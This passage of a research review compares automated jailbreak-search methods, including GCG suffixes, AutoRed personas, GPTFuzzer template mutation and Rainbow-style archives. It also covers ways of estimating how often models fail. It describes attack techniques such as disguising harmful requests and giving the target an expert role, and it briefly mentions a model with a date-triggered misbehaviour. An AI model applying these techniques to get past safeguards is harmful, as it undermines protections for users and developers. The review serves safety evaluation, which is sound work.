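| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, high threshold | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| DiveR-CT, low threshold | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The novelty rewards restored most of the lost variety with almost no drop in success rate. DiveR-CT made the wording considerably more varied, but at the high threshold its gain in variety of meaning is about the size of the variation between training runs. The low threshold added a little more variety but cut the success rate by almost half.

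These searches depend heavily on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT produced cybersecurity attacks that it hadn't produced before. Without a benchmark of harmful requests to list the harms to look for, the search can find only those its judge detects.

Zhao and colleagues still think this is better than learning from a curated set of attacks, which they describe as a chicken-and-egg problem. A method that imitates known attacks is unlikely to search for a new kind until someone supplies an example of it.

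### Unreadable prompts aren't necessarily varied

GCG, the token-level suffix search from the earlier comparisons, produces the least readable prompts. It chooses which suffix tokens to change using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the model's output, and keeps the changes that make a forbidden response more likely. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so testers usually run the search on an open model and then try the resulting strings on others.

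Dropping the realism requirement doesn't widen a search that keeps its seeds. GCG follows no rules of grammar, but it changes only the suffix and leaves the harmful request as it was, so its prompts cover no more subjects than the list of requests it started from. Diao and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of prompts. GCG scored 0.47, while GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written jailbreaks, scored 0.65.

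### AutoRed's imagined users

AutoRed starts from personas rather than harmful requests. It uses 200,000 personas that language models had produced from web text, such as a dog owner who wants to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and an engineer who looks after satellite systems. For each persona, an attacker model wrote ten questions meant to draw out risky information without sounding harmful, two million in total. AutoRed used Mistral Large 2 as the attacker because the method needs a model that follows instructions well but has fairly weak safety training.

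Sending two million questions to several targets would take a long time, so Diao and colleagues trained a verifier to predict which ones would draw unsafe responses. They first sent 50,000 of the questions to six small open models and had Llama Guard 2 judge the responses. Each question's score was the number of models that responded unsafely, from 0 to 6. They then trained the verifier to predict this score from the question alone. When it rated a question above 3, it was right 68% of the time.

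The verifier scored the remaining questions without needing answers from any target. The 820 questions it scored 6 became the hard set, and the 6,342 it scored 5 became the medium set.

In a reflection loop, the attacker tries to write a subtler version of a low-scoring question, and the verifier scores the result. In one round, Mistral Large 2 rewrote 50,000 questions that had scored 0, and 618 of the new versions scored 5 or 6. These succeeded on GPT-4o 61.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the originals. Mistral 7B, a much smaller attacker, produced 1,628 such questions in the same test. In a separate test of attackers, a small Llama 3 model with stronger safety training produced no high-scoring questions. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that suitable attackers may become scarce as models get safer.

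They tested the finished sets on eight larger models. The table shows four of them and gives the percentage of prompts that drew a response Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe:

| Prompt set | Where it starts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V2 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed, hard | Personas | 81.83 | 43.54 | 83.78 | 81.46 |
| AutoRed, medium | Personas | 77.67 | 29.19 | 82.36 | 74.98 |
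| ReNeLLM | Harmful requests, rewritten and placed inside another task | 74.91 | 9.65 | 81.25 | 41.30 |
| CodeChameleon | Harmful requests, encrypted | 11.46 | 3.50 | 86.95 | 1.95 |
| GPTFuzzer | Human-written jailbreaks | 5.51 | 0.62 | 32.36 | 1.10 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests, unaltered | 3.14 | 0.84 | 5.57 | 2.86 |

AutoRed's hard set beat ReNeLLM by only 7 points on GPT-4o but by 34 on Claude, and CodeChameleon beat both on DeepSeek. The hard set was most impressive for its consistency. It succeeded on more than 60% of prompts for every model except Claude, while ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon did very well on some models and badly on others. Its prompts were also the most varied, with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for ReNeLLM, the most varied of the seeded methods.

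Diao and colleagues conclude that seeds limit the alternatives, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeds because the prompt sets differ in several other ways.

### What the verifier contributed

The hard set contains roughly one in every 2,400 questions that the verifier scored. ReNeLLM's prompts were also filtered, by testing them against Claude 2, but the study mentions no such filter for the other sets. So the table compares a tiny, carefully selected fraction of AutoRed's output with prompts that mostly weren't selected for success.

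The study's own figures make it possible to estimate how AutoRed would do without the verifier. Diao and colleagues report how a sample of 100,000 questions scored, and how often questions with each score succeeded on GPT-4o:

| Verifier score | Share of generated questions | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.56% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10.10% | 4.73% |
| 2 | 0.48% | 36.75% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 42.59% |
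| 4 | 0.22% | 53.15% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 77.67% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 81.83% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding up the results gives a success rate of about 1.7%, lower than the 3.14% for BeaverTails, a list of undisguised harmful requests. Many of the low-scoring questions are harmless, such as one about what people can learn from the villain in the Superman films.

Most of the 81.83% comes from selecting a few questions out of many. That may well be a good way to build a test set, but it doesn't show whether seeds limit a search. To find that out, one would have to generate two million prompts from seeds, train a verifier on them in the same way, and keep the best 820.

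The choice of target models also favors AutoRed in most of the results. Its verifier was trained on scores from six small models in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and six of the eight models in the final test, all but GPT-4o and Claude, belong to the same families. The Claude result is therefore the best evidence for AutoRed, which succeeded against Claude more than four times as often as ReNeLLM, even though ReNeLLM's filter had used an earlier Claude model.

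### Are the questions harmful?

Llama Guard 2 produced the scores that trained the verifier and also judged the final results. If it wrongly flags certain harmless responses, the verifier will learn to select the questions that lead to them, and the same mistakes will count as successes. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary reinforcement learning, whose success rate dropped sharply when they rescored the prompts with a classifier that the attacker hadn't trained against.

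Diao and colleagues checked the judge against three human experts on 200 samples from AutoRed and 200 from ReNeLLM. It scored 0.83 and 0.75 respectively on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect judge. This agreement is decent, and better than GPT-4o or Claude achieved as judges. But F1 doesn't show whether most errors were false alarms, which would inflate AutoRed's success rate.

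Other results also suggest that some of the questions may be innocent. Diao and colleagues asked each model whether a question could lead to a risky response, without having it answer. DeepSeek judged only 7.8% of the hard set risky, and Llama 3 70B 16.0%. Llama Guard 2 itself rated 17.8% of these questions unsafe. Diao and colleagues think the questions hide their intent too well for the models to notice, but it is also possible that many have no harmful intent.

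GPT-4o's results favour their explanation. It recognised 70.2% of the hard questions as risky, yet the judge rated 81.83% of its answers to the hard questions unsafe, so it must have given unsafe answers to many questions it could recognise as risky. The examples in the study suggest otherwise, because many developers would be content with the answers. The dog owner asks for home remedies to use in place of antibiotics, and DeepSeek suggests honey and colloidal silver while repeatedly advising a visit to the vet. The engineer asks about neglected security flaws in satellite communications, and GPT-4o lists some with a fix for each.

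### Personas are seeds too

Some of AutoRed's variety score of 0.83 must come from its personas rather than from anything the attacker invented, because each finished prompt begins with a description of the persona, and the personas have very different jobs. The prompts also vary much less in tactic than in subject. In nearly all of them, a plausible person asks a single question, often a technical one. Average similarity in meaning doesn't capture this well, but WildTeaming's count of separate tactics would.

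Personas also count as seeds, and Diao and colleagues measured how much they help by generating 100,000 questions with them and 100,000 without. With personas, 373 questions scored 5 or 6, about 14 times as many as the 26 without. The questions generated without personas tended to be simple and direct. This is the closest the study comes to a fair comparison of seeded and seedless generation.

Because the personas come from web text, they also tie the prompts to real life. Healthcare accounts for 21% of the hard set, construction for 19% and manufacturing for 14%. A pharmacist or a builder might ask some of these questions. AutoRed is therefore good evidence that a search can work without harmful requests as seeds, but it doesn't show that a search should start from nothing. Jailbreak-Zero, another method that avoids example attacks, starts from written safety policies.

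Diao and colleagues also used the hard set as seeds for two other attacks, AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. Their figures show a lower success rate in all four comparisons, although they report consistent improvement. With CodeChameleon on Vicuna 7B, the rate fell from 68.70% to 41.14%. The questions were more useful for defence. Training a small Llama 3 model to refuse 2,000 questions from the medium set cut ReNeLLM's success rate against it from 44.55% to 19.35%. ReNeLLM's prompts look quite different from AutoRed's, so the training evidently taught the model more than how to recognise AutoRed's style.

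### When the attacker never succeeds

Perez and colleagues' attacker had thousands of successes to learn from before its reinforcement learning began, but an attacker may have none against a model that refuses almost everything. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) studies this cold-start problem.

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to write prompts that scored better than its others. If the target refuses every prompt, they all score 0, and the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 would work and the attacker tries 64 in each round of training. The chance of at least one success in a round is about 0.6%, so the first success would take more than 150 rounds on average.

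To find forbidden requests where this would happen, Burzyński and colleagues picked ones that an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed to get answered in thousands of attempts. They chose four requests for each of three target setups and trained a separate attacker on each of the twelve cases. Training directly against the target produced successes in only one case. Their remedy, which gives the attacker easier targets first, had a higher average success rate than direct training in all twelve. Its average success rates ranged from below 1% to 61% of prompts, and some training runs still failed completely.

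The problem was less severe when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. Direct training then succeeded with 56.4% of prompts against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 39 requests the attacker hadn't seen. The remedy reached 54.3%, and a rival method that gives the attacker partial credit reached 62.8%. Training on several requests probably helped because the attacker succeeded early on the easier ones and applied what it learned to the harder ones. However, the same direct training reached only 7.0% against Google's Gemma 4.

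Starting from a human-written attack that occasionally works would also get the attacker past a cold start, because it would have some successes from the start. Burzyński and colleagues didn't test a seeded attacker, so their results don't show whether seeding would beat their remedy.

Burzyński and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that a search without seeds will find what people haven't thought of. Their successful attackers, though trained separately on different requests, often arrived at the same strategy of giving the target an expert role and presenting the request as teaching. The researchers note that this resembles role-playing jailbreaks people were already using.

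### Seeds that another model writes

A tester can also have one model write the seeds and another write the attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a team at NVIDIA gave a large model a description of a goal, such as getting the target to produce malware. The model wrote concrete instances of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and a checklist for judging success. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then wrote the attack from an instance and a disguise.

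The small model didn't face a cold start, since 33.89% of its attacks succeeded before any training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 85% on the goals the model had practised. On new goals, the rate rose from 20.87% to only 29.35%. A language model with the checklist judged attacks on the practised goals, while fixed detection programs judged attacks on the new ones. The two sets of figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but training clearly helped much less on the new goals.

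The trained attacker didn't get stuck on one question as Perez and colleagues' attacker had. The team found little sign that it was exploiting its judge, and suggests that the detailed, varied instructions helped prevent this. In an early experiment with a single goal and a fixed detection program as judge, the attacks were simpler and the attacker exploited the judge more often. But training didn't increase variety. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and caused others to collapse.

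The untrained model received the same seeds, so the experiment measures the value of the training, not of the seeds. But it does show one way that seeds written by a model can go wrong. On some of the new goals, every attacker scored zero because the large model had changed the details of the goal while writing the seeds, so the attackers were pursuing something the detection program wasn't checking for. A person reading the seeds could have caught this, but that would have taken some of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

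Seeds from a model may also have gaps that reflect its biases. Perez and colleagues warned that a biased model writes more about some subjects and groups than others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to make the less common ones more likely to appear. A larger sample helps if the model rarely writes about a subject, but not if it never does.

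## The case that the two methods answer different questions

Some researchers think the dispute over whether realistic seeds or seedless generation is better at finding failures confuses two jobs. An adversarial search tests whether anyone can make the model fail in a certain way, while sampling real use estimates how often the model will fail that way once people are using it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. On this view, testers can't say which method finds more failures until they decide what they will use the failures for.

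A developer who wants a list of weaknesses to repair needs examples, and how the search found them hardly matters. A developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people also needs to know how often the model fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a search can mislead by finding failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing others because it looked in the wrong place or got stuck.

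Chouldechova and colleagues make the related point that the probability an attack success rate estimates depends on which harmful goals attackers have, how common each goal is and what resources attackers can use. If researchers don't specify these things, it's unclear what their attack success rate measures.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot's users send two types of prompt. All the numbers here are invented.

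| | Share of real prompts | How often the model fails | Failures per 100,000 real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 99.9% | 0.001% | About 1 |
| Type B | 0.1% | 2% | 2 |

The prevalence is about 3 failures per 100,000 prompts. Only one prompt in 1,000 is type B, but these prompts cause two-thirds of the failures, so a sensible red team concentrates on them. If 90% of its test set is type B, the model fails on about 1.8% of the test prompts, roughly 600 times the rate in real use.

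The tester also can't keep dividing by 600 for later versions of the model. Suppose the next version fails half as often on type B but ten times as often on type A. The failure rate on the test set then falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, even though the prevalence rises from 3 to 11 per 100,000.

### How many prompts it takes to find one failure

If each prompt independently fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 0.05:

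$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

At 3 failures per 100,000, a tester needs about 100,000 random real prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a search raises the failure rate to 1%, 299 prompts are enough (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). A search that keeps writing near-copies of one prompt would need more, because its attempts aren't independent, but still far fewer than 100,000.

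Query counts don't measure one risk of searching for failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This is a bigger worry for an agent with access to real files than for a chatbot.

Once a tester has reproduced a failure, they know the model is capable of it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that risks aren't necessarily low just because a red team found none, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

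Kaur shows that the value of a failed search depends on how often the same search would succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 needs roughly 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far. But if the search breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is not evidence either way, however high its attack success rate. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure the real ones before treating a failed search as evidence of safety.

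### Correcting for a skewed test set

A tester can sometimes recover the prevalence from a skewed test set. Let $p(x)$ now be the probability that a real prompt is $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that a test prompt is $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the model fails on it. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The expected failure rate in real use equals the average, over the test distribution, of failure times the ratio of the prompt's probability in real use to its probability in testing. This method, called importance weighting, gives less weight to failures on prompts that are more common in the test set than in real use, and more weight to failures on prompts that are less common.

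In the example, the ratio is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011, for type B and 0.999/0.1, or 9.99, for type A. The corrected rate is:

$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times \frac{0.001}{0.9} + 0.1 \times 0.00001 \times \frac{0.999}{0.1} \approx 0.00003$$

This is 3 per 100,000 again, but only as an average over many test sets. A single test set of 10,000 prompts contains about 1,000 of type A. There is a 99% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimate is about 2 per 100,000. In nearly all the remaining cases, one type A prompt fails and the estimate jumps to about 102 per 100,000. The test set would need more than three times as many prompts to estimate the prevalence as precisely as random sampling does.

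The best mix for estimating prevalence is only about 4% type B, because the ideal number of prompts of each type is roughly proportional to that type's share of real use times the square root of its failure rate. The best mix for finding a failure is 100% type B. So even a tester who knows all the ratios can't choose one set of prompts that is best for both jobs.

### When the correction breaks down

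Importance weighting works well when the ratios are known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on very small models with artificial inputs whose probabilities they had set. They estimated how often a model would produce particular tokens whose true rates lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimate could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be much use. Importance weighting generally beat both random sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal values. One version borrowed its search from GCG, the suffix optimiser, so a method built for attacks can also help measure a rate.

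Nobody knows the probability that a chatbot user will type a particular paragraph. The other side of the ratio, the probability that an attack method will generate that paragraph, can be just as hard to calculate, because methods such as PAIR revise a prompt over several rounds and AutoRed discards most of the prompts it generates.

Grouping prompts into types avoids this problem, because the tester needs only each type's share of real use. But it works only if the type B prompts in the test fail as often as the ones users send, and a search selects the ones that fail most. If the search finds type B prompts that fail 20% of the time, the corrected estimate is 21 per 100,000, which is seven times too high.

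The correction also can't account for prompts the search never produces. Suppose another 0.1% of real prompts are of type C and the model fails on half of them, which adds 50 failures per 100,000 prompts. If the search never produces a type C prompt, the estimate stays at about 3, and the results don't show the gap. Wu and Hilton note that the method is at least as hard as adversarial search, because it will probably return an estimate of zero if the search can't find a failing input.

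In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoid the unknown ratio by weighting responses instead of prompts. They alter the target's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered model. They can calculate both probabilities because they have both models. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

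This measures how often a given prompt produces a failure, but not how often people send it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an average for "type B" may hide wide variation.

### Forecasting from a small test set

Jones and colleagues forecast failures too rare to appear in a test set, without searching for them. They rely on the effect of repeated sampling that Chouldechova and colleagues found in Llama 2. Angell and colleagues also found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one response to 74.0% with 10,000.

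For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues measure the probability $p$ that the model fails, even if this is tiny, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Extending the line gives a forecast of $\psi_n$ for a larger $n$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values from many different distributions behave alike.

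Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 fails once in 100 million tries, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the zeros in the tries per failure, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail once in 100 tries, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. A tester who had seen no failures could then forecast that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one that fails regularly.

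In the main experiments, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. The team made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the single worst query, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they reassure the developer, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

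Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The team also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed search budget on many queries from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the choice made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude, 79% of their choices were correct.

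The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that the linear trend continues beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and used a language model to write all the test inputs. They left adaptive attackers and changes in how people use a model for later work.

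Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, which real users wrote, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. They say this could be because the line bends or because the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. The invented example has the second problem. A random sample of 100 real prompts has a 90% chance of containing no type B, and in that case the line would describe only type A. A search that finds type B could at least alert the tester to include it.

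### Attackers choose their prompts

An attacker who knows about type B can send only prompts of that type, so the model fails on 2% of their attempts, compared with 3 per 100,000 for prompts drawn at random from past traffic. About 150 tries give them a 95% chance of at least one success. If they share the trick and type B grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, the prevalence of failures rises from 3 to 21 per 100,000, although the model hasn't changed.

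The best objection to relying on prevalence is that a prompt's rarity in past traffic does not limit the risk from misuse, because people who want the failure will look for prompts that cause it and can keep trying. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a summary of the forecasting study, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

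Rare inputs can also become common without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Someone estimating the prevalence of that failure from today's logs would get zero.

For misuse, the effort an attacker needs, in queries, skill and access to the model, is a more useful measure than the average failure rate. A low average is not reassuring when one success could be catastrophic. An adversarial search can estimate the effort needed, but only for attackers with similar resources. A search that stops after 300 queries reveals little about what someone could do with a million.

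The objection is weaker when nobody wants the failure. The user whose agent emailed every student's payment status wasn't trying to cause a leak, and would have no reason to look for wording that did. For accidents like that, the right thing to measure is how often ordinary instructions go wrong, and a search can't measure that without a good estimate of how often people write such instructions.

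## Which starting point finds more failures for the same number of queries

A tester who wants examples of failures to repair needs to know which starting point produces the most from a fixed number of queries, such as 10,000. Few studies answer this directly, because researchers usually compare whole methods. Methods that start from different text also tend to use different attacker models and searches, and sometimes different judges, so nobody can tell which difference produced the gain. WildTeaming's comparison with PAIR and AutoRed's comparison with methods that use seeds both have this problem.

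### What a fair test needs

A fair test would run the same search from different starting points, such as logged user queries, known jailbreaks, a benchmark's harmful requests and no text at all. Everything else would stay the same, including the attacker model, the ways of altering text, the target, the judge and the query budget.

Several details could still spoil the result:

- The budget has to cover every query, including those that train a filter or produce prompts the tester later discards.
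- The tester should also send the seeds unaltered, as many times as the search sends altered versions. Otherwise repeated sampling can look like the effect of the search.
- Every run should look for the same harms, because a search that picks its own goals can pick easy ones.
- People should check some of the flagged responses from each run, since the judge may make more mistakes on one kind of prompt than on another.
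- Each run needs several repeats, because these searches involve a lot of chance.

Testers can then compare starting points by the number of different, confirmed failures each finds per 1,000 queries. This measure still slightly overstates the efficiency of known jailbreaks, because their inventors already spent many queries getting them to work, and the tester's budget doesn't include those queries.

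None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but some give partial answers by keeping most of the search fixed while changing one part.

### Starting from attacks that no longer work

GPTFuzzer (Yu et al., published at USENIX Security 2024 as LLM-Fuzzer) starts with a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates and uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite them in the five ways described earlier. If the judge flags the target's response to a rewritten template, GPTFuzzer adds that template to the pool, where it can be rewritten again.

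The search has to decide which template to work on next. It arranges the templates as a family tree and gives each a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

$r$ is the total reward that the template and its descendants have earned, $n$ is the number of times the search has passed through the template, and $N$ is the same count for its parent. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. If $N$ is 11, a template that succeeded in 5 of 10 tries scores 1.19, while one that failed its only try scores 2.19, so the search selects the one that failed. Yu and colleagues also reduced the reward for templates many generations from a seed and let the search stop at an ancestor 10% of the time, so that it wouldn't keep rewriting templates from one family.

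They labelled 7,700 responses by hand and trained a small RoBERTa classifier on most of them to act as the judge. It classified 96% of the remaining responses correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4.

The main experiment began with very weak seeds, since none of the 77 templates had worked on any of the 100 questions. The search could use up to 500 queries per question. Mutated templates worked on about 97 of the questions for GPT-3.5, after an average of 225 queries, and on 90 for Llama 2, after an average of 345.

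The original templates might also have worked on many of these questions if Yu and colleagues had made 500 tries with them. The templates had failed on each question in only about 77 tries per model, while the search then made up to 500. An attack that works once in 200 tries has a 68% chance of failing 77 times in a row and a 92% chance of working at least once in 500. So the result may not show that mutation can rescue useless seeds.

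False alarms are also a problem when a search stops at the first flagged response. The judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless responses in its validation set. The rate must have been lower on the targets' refusals, or the searches would have ended after about 37 queries on average. But even a rate of 0.3% gives a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 queries.

In a second experiment, the search used 50,000 queries in total to try about 500 new templates on all 100 questions. The best one worked on 89% of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 58% on Llama 2, with a single response to each. Repeatedly sampling templates that had failed on every question couldn't produce those rates, and neither could a false alarm rate of a few percent. In another run, the search's five best templates were tested on 100 new questions and on models it hadn't attacked. On seven of those models, at least one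 of the five worked for more than 80% of the questions, although they did badly on Gemini.

Mutation evidently turned failed attacks into effective ones. But this doesn't show that the search needed the failed attacks as seeds, because Yu and colleagues didn't run it from an empty pool.

### Choosing where to spend the queries

In the same study, Yu and colleagues changed only the rule for picking templates and kept the seeds, the judge and the budget the same. On Llama 2, the best template found with their own rule worked on 58% of the questions, compared with 34% when the search picked templates at random and 29% when it took them in turn. Removing any one of the five kinds of mutation lowered this figure much less, to between 51% and 56%.

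A tester with a fixed pool of seeds can gain a lot by using earlier responses to decide which seeds deserve more queries. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does this with a pool of user inputs, called Bayesian red teaming. After each batch of queries, a statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which untried inputs are likely to make the target fail. One version of the method sends those inputs as they are, and another edits them first. With the same number of queries, both versions found more varied failures than choosing inputs at random from the same pool.

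The selection method and the random baseline drew from the same pool of user inputs, so comparing them is a good test of selection but doesn't show whether user inputs are a good place to start.

### Twenty queries per success

Later work made fuzzing much more query-efficient without changing what it starts from. In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) added five kinds of mutation, new rules for choosing templates and mutations, and ways to save queries. They compared TurboFuzzLLM with GPTFuzzer on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, using the same judge, the same mutating model and a budget of 4,000 queries. On GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% of the requests and TurboFuzzLLM on 98%.

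Goel and colleagues also report that TurboFuzzLLM needed 20 queries per success on GPT-4o, compared with 73 for GPTFuzzer. They divide the total number of queries by the number of requests broken, which for TurboFuzzLLM is 4,000 divided by 196, or about 20. Because both methods used nearly the whole query budget, this figure only restates the success rate.

TurboFuzzLLM's figure also can't be compared with the 225 queries that Yu and colleagues report. They ran a separate search for each question and chose questions on which every seed had failed. TurboFuzzLLM tries each template on many requests, so one good template can work on dozens of them with few extra queries.

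TurboFuzzLLM's most important improvement was to drop failing templates early. GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every request, so with 200 requests and 4,000 queries it can test only 20 templates, whereas in its own paper it had enough queries for 500. TurboFuzzLLM drops a template that has failed on 10% of the requests, which here means 20 queries instead of 200. When Goel and colleagues turned off only this feature, the success rate fell from 98% to 31%.

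That last run may have tested only the unaltered seeds. TurboFuzzLLM begins with a warm-up that sends the original templates unaltered. Without early exit, 20 original templates would use up all 4,000 queries, so if Goel and colleagues kept the original 77, the run would have ended before any mutation. The 31% would then come from the unaltered templates alone, slightly above the 28% for GPTFuzzer with mutation. This is only a guess, since they don't describe the run this way, but it shows why testers should always report how the unaltered seeds do.

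### Six lists of questions in the same loop

A search that rewards only success tends to keep returning to the same attacks. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) prevents this by storing prompts in a grid, with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each style of attack. One cell might hold the best prompt so far for eliciting violent content through role play. A new prompt can replace only the prompt already in its cell, so variations of one attack can't displace all the others.

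*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the archive so that a cell can hold many prompts. In each round, the software picks a stored prompt and a cell at random, and a language model writes several versions of the prompt to fit that cell. The software drops versions whose wording is too close to the original and sends the rest to the target. It keeps every version whose response the judge rates as more than 60% likely to be unsafe.

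Dang and colleagues filled the archive from six different lists of harmful questions, taking 150 questions from each. The target, the attacker model, the judge and the number of rounds (1,000) stayed the same. This comes close to the fair test described above. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six lists:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% to 47.1% | 69.8% to 75.5% |
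| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9% to 32.2% | 79.1% to 86.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.7% to 14.4% | 40.5% to 86.6% |

The choice of starting list made only a modest difference on Llama and Qwen but a large one on Gemma. RainbowPlus's success rate there was about 83% or higher with five of the lists, but only 40.5% with the sixth. Rainbow Teaming did about five times as well with its best list as with its worst. Gemma was also the hardest target for Rainbow Teaming, so the starting list may matter most when successes are rare.

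The RainbowPlus figures probably understate how much the lists differ. The success rate appears to cover only prompts in the finished archive, and RainbowPlus adds a prompt to the archive only after one judge has rated its response unsafe. A larger judge from the same family, Llama Guard 3, then rates the response again. Two lists could both score 80% even if one produced ten times as many prompts, so the number of different successes would be a better measure. The same filter accounts for some of RainbowPlus's lead over Rainbow Teaming, which keeps the better of two prompts even if neither works.

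All six lists contain harmful questions that researchers compiled, so the experiment compares different sets of harmful questions as starting points. The archive can also start from prompts that a language model writes, so researchers could use the same loop to test a seedless start.

### Experts and ordinary users

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to the RainbowPlus loop. When the attacker rewrites a prompt, it also gets a description of a person and has to write as that person would. Some personas are "red-teaming experts", such as a political strategist, and others are "regular AI users", such as a yoga instructor. In two further versions, a language model writes a new persona to suit each prompt and keeps it if it fits at least as well as the current one.

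Every version used the same selection of up to 150 HarmBench requests and ran for 200 rounds of 10 prompts. GPT-4o was the attacker, the target and the judge, so the success rate in the table is the share of the 2,000 prompts whose responses GPT-4o judged unsafe. The variety score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
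| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Expert: political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts written to suit each prompt | 23% | 0.62 |
| Users written to suit each prompt | 15% | 0.67 |

The abstract claims improvements in success rate of "up to 144.1%". That figure is the relative increase over RainbowPlus for the best persona alone, the historical revisionist, which raised the rate from 11% to 28%. The absolute gain is 17 percentage points, or roughly 340 more successes in 2,000 prompts.

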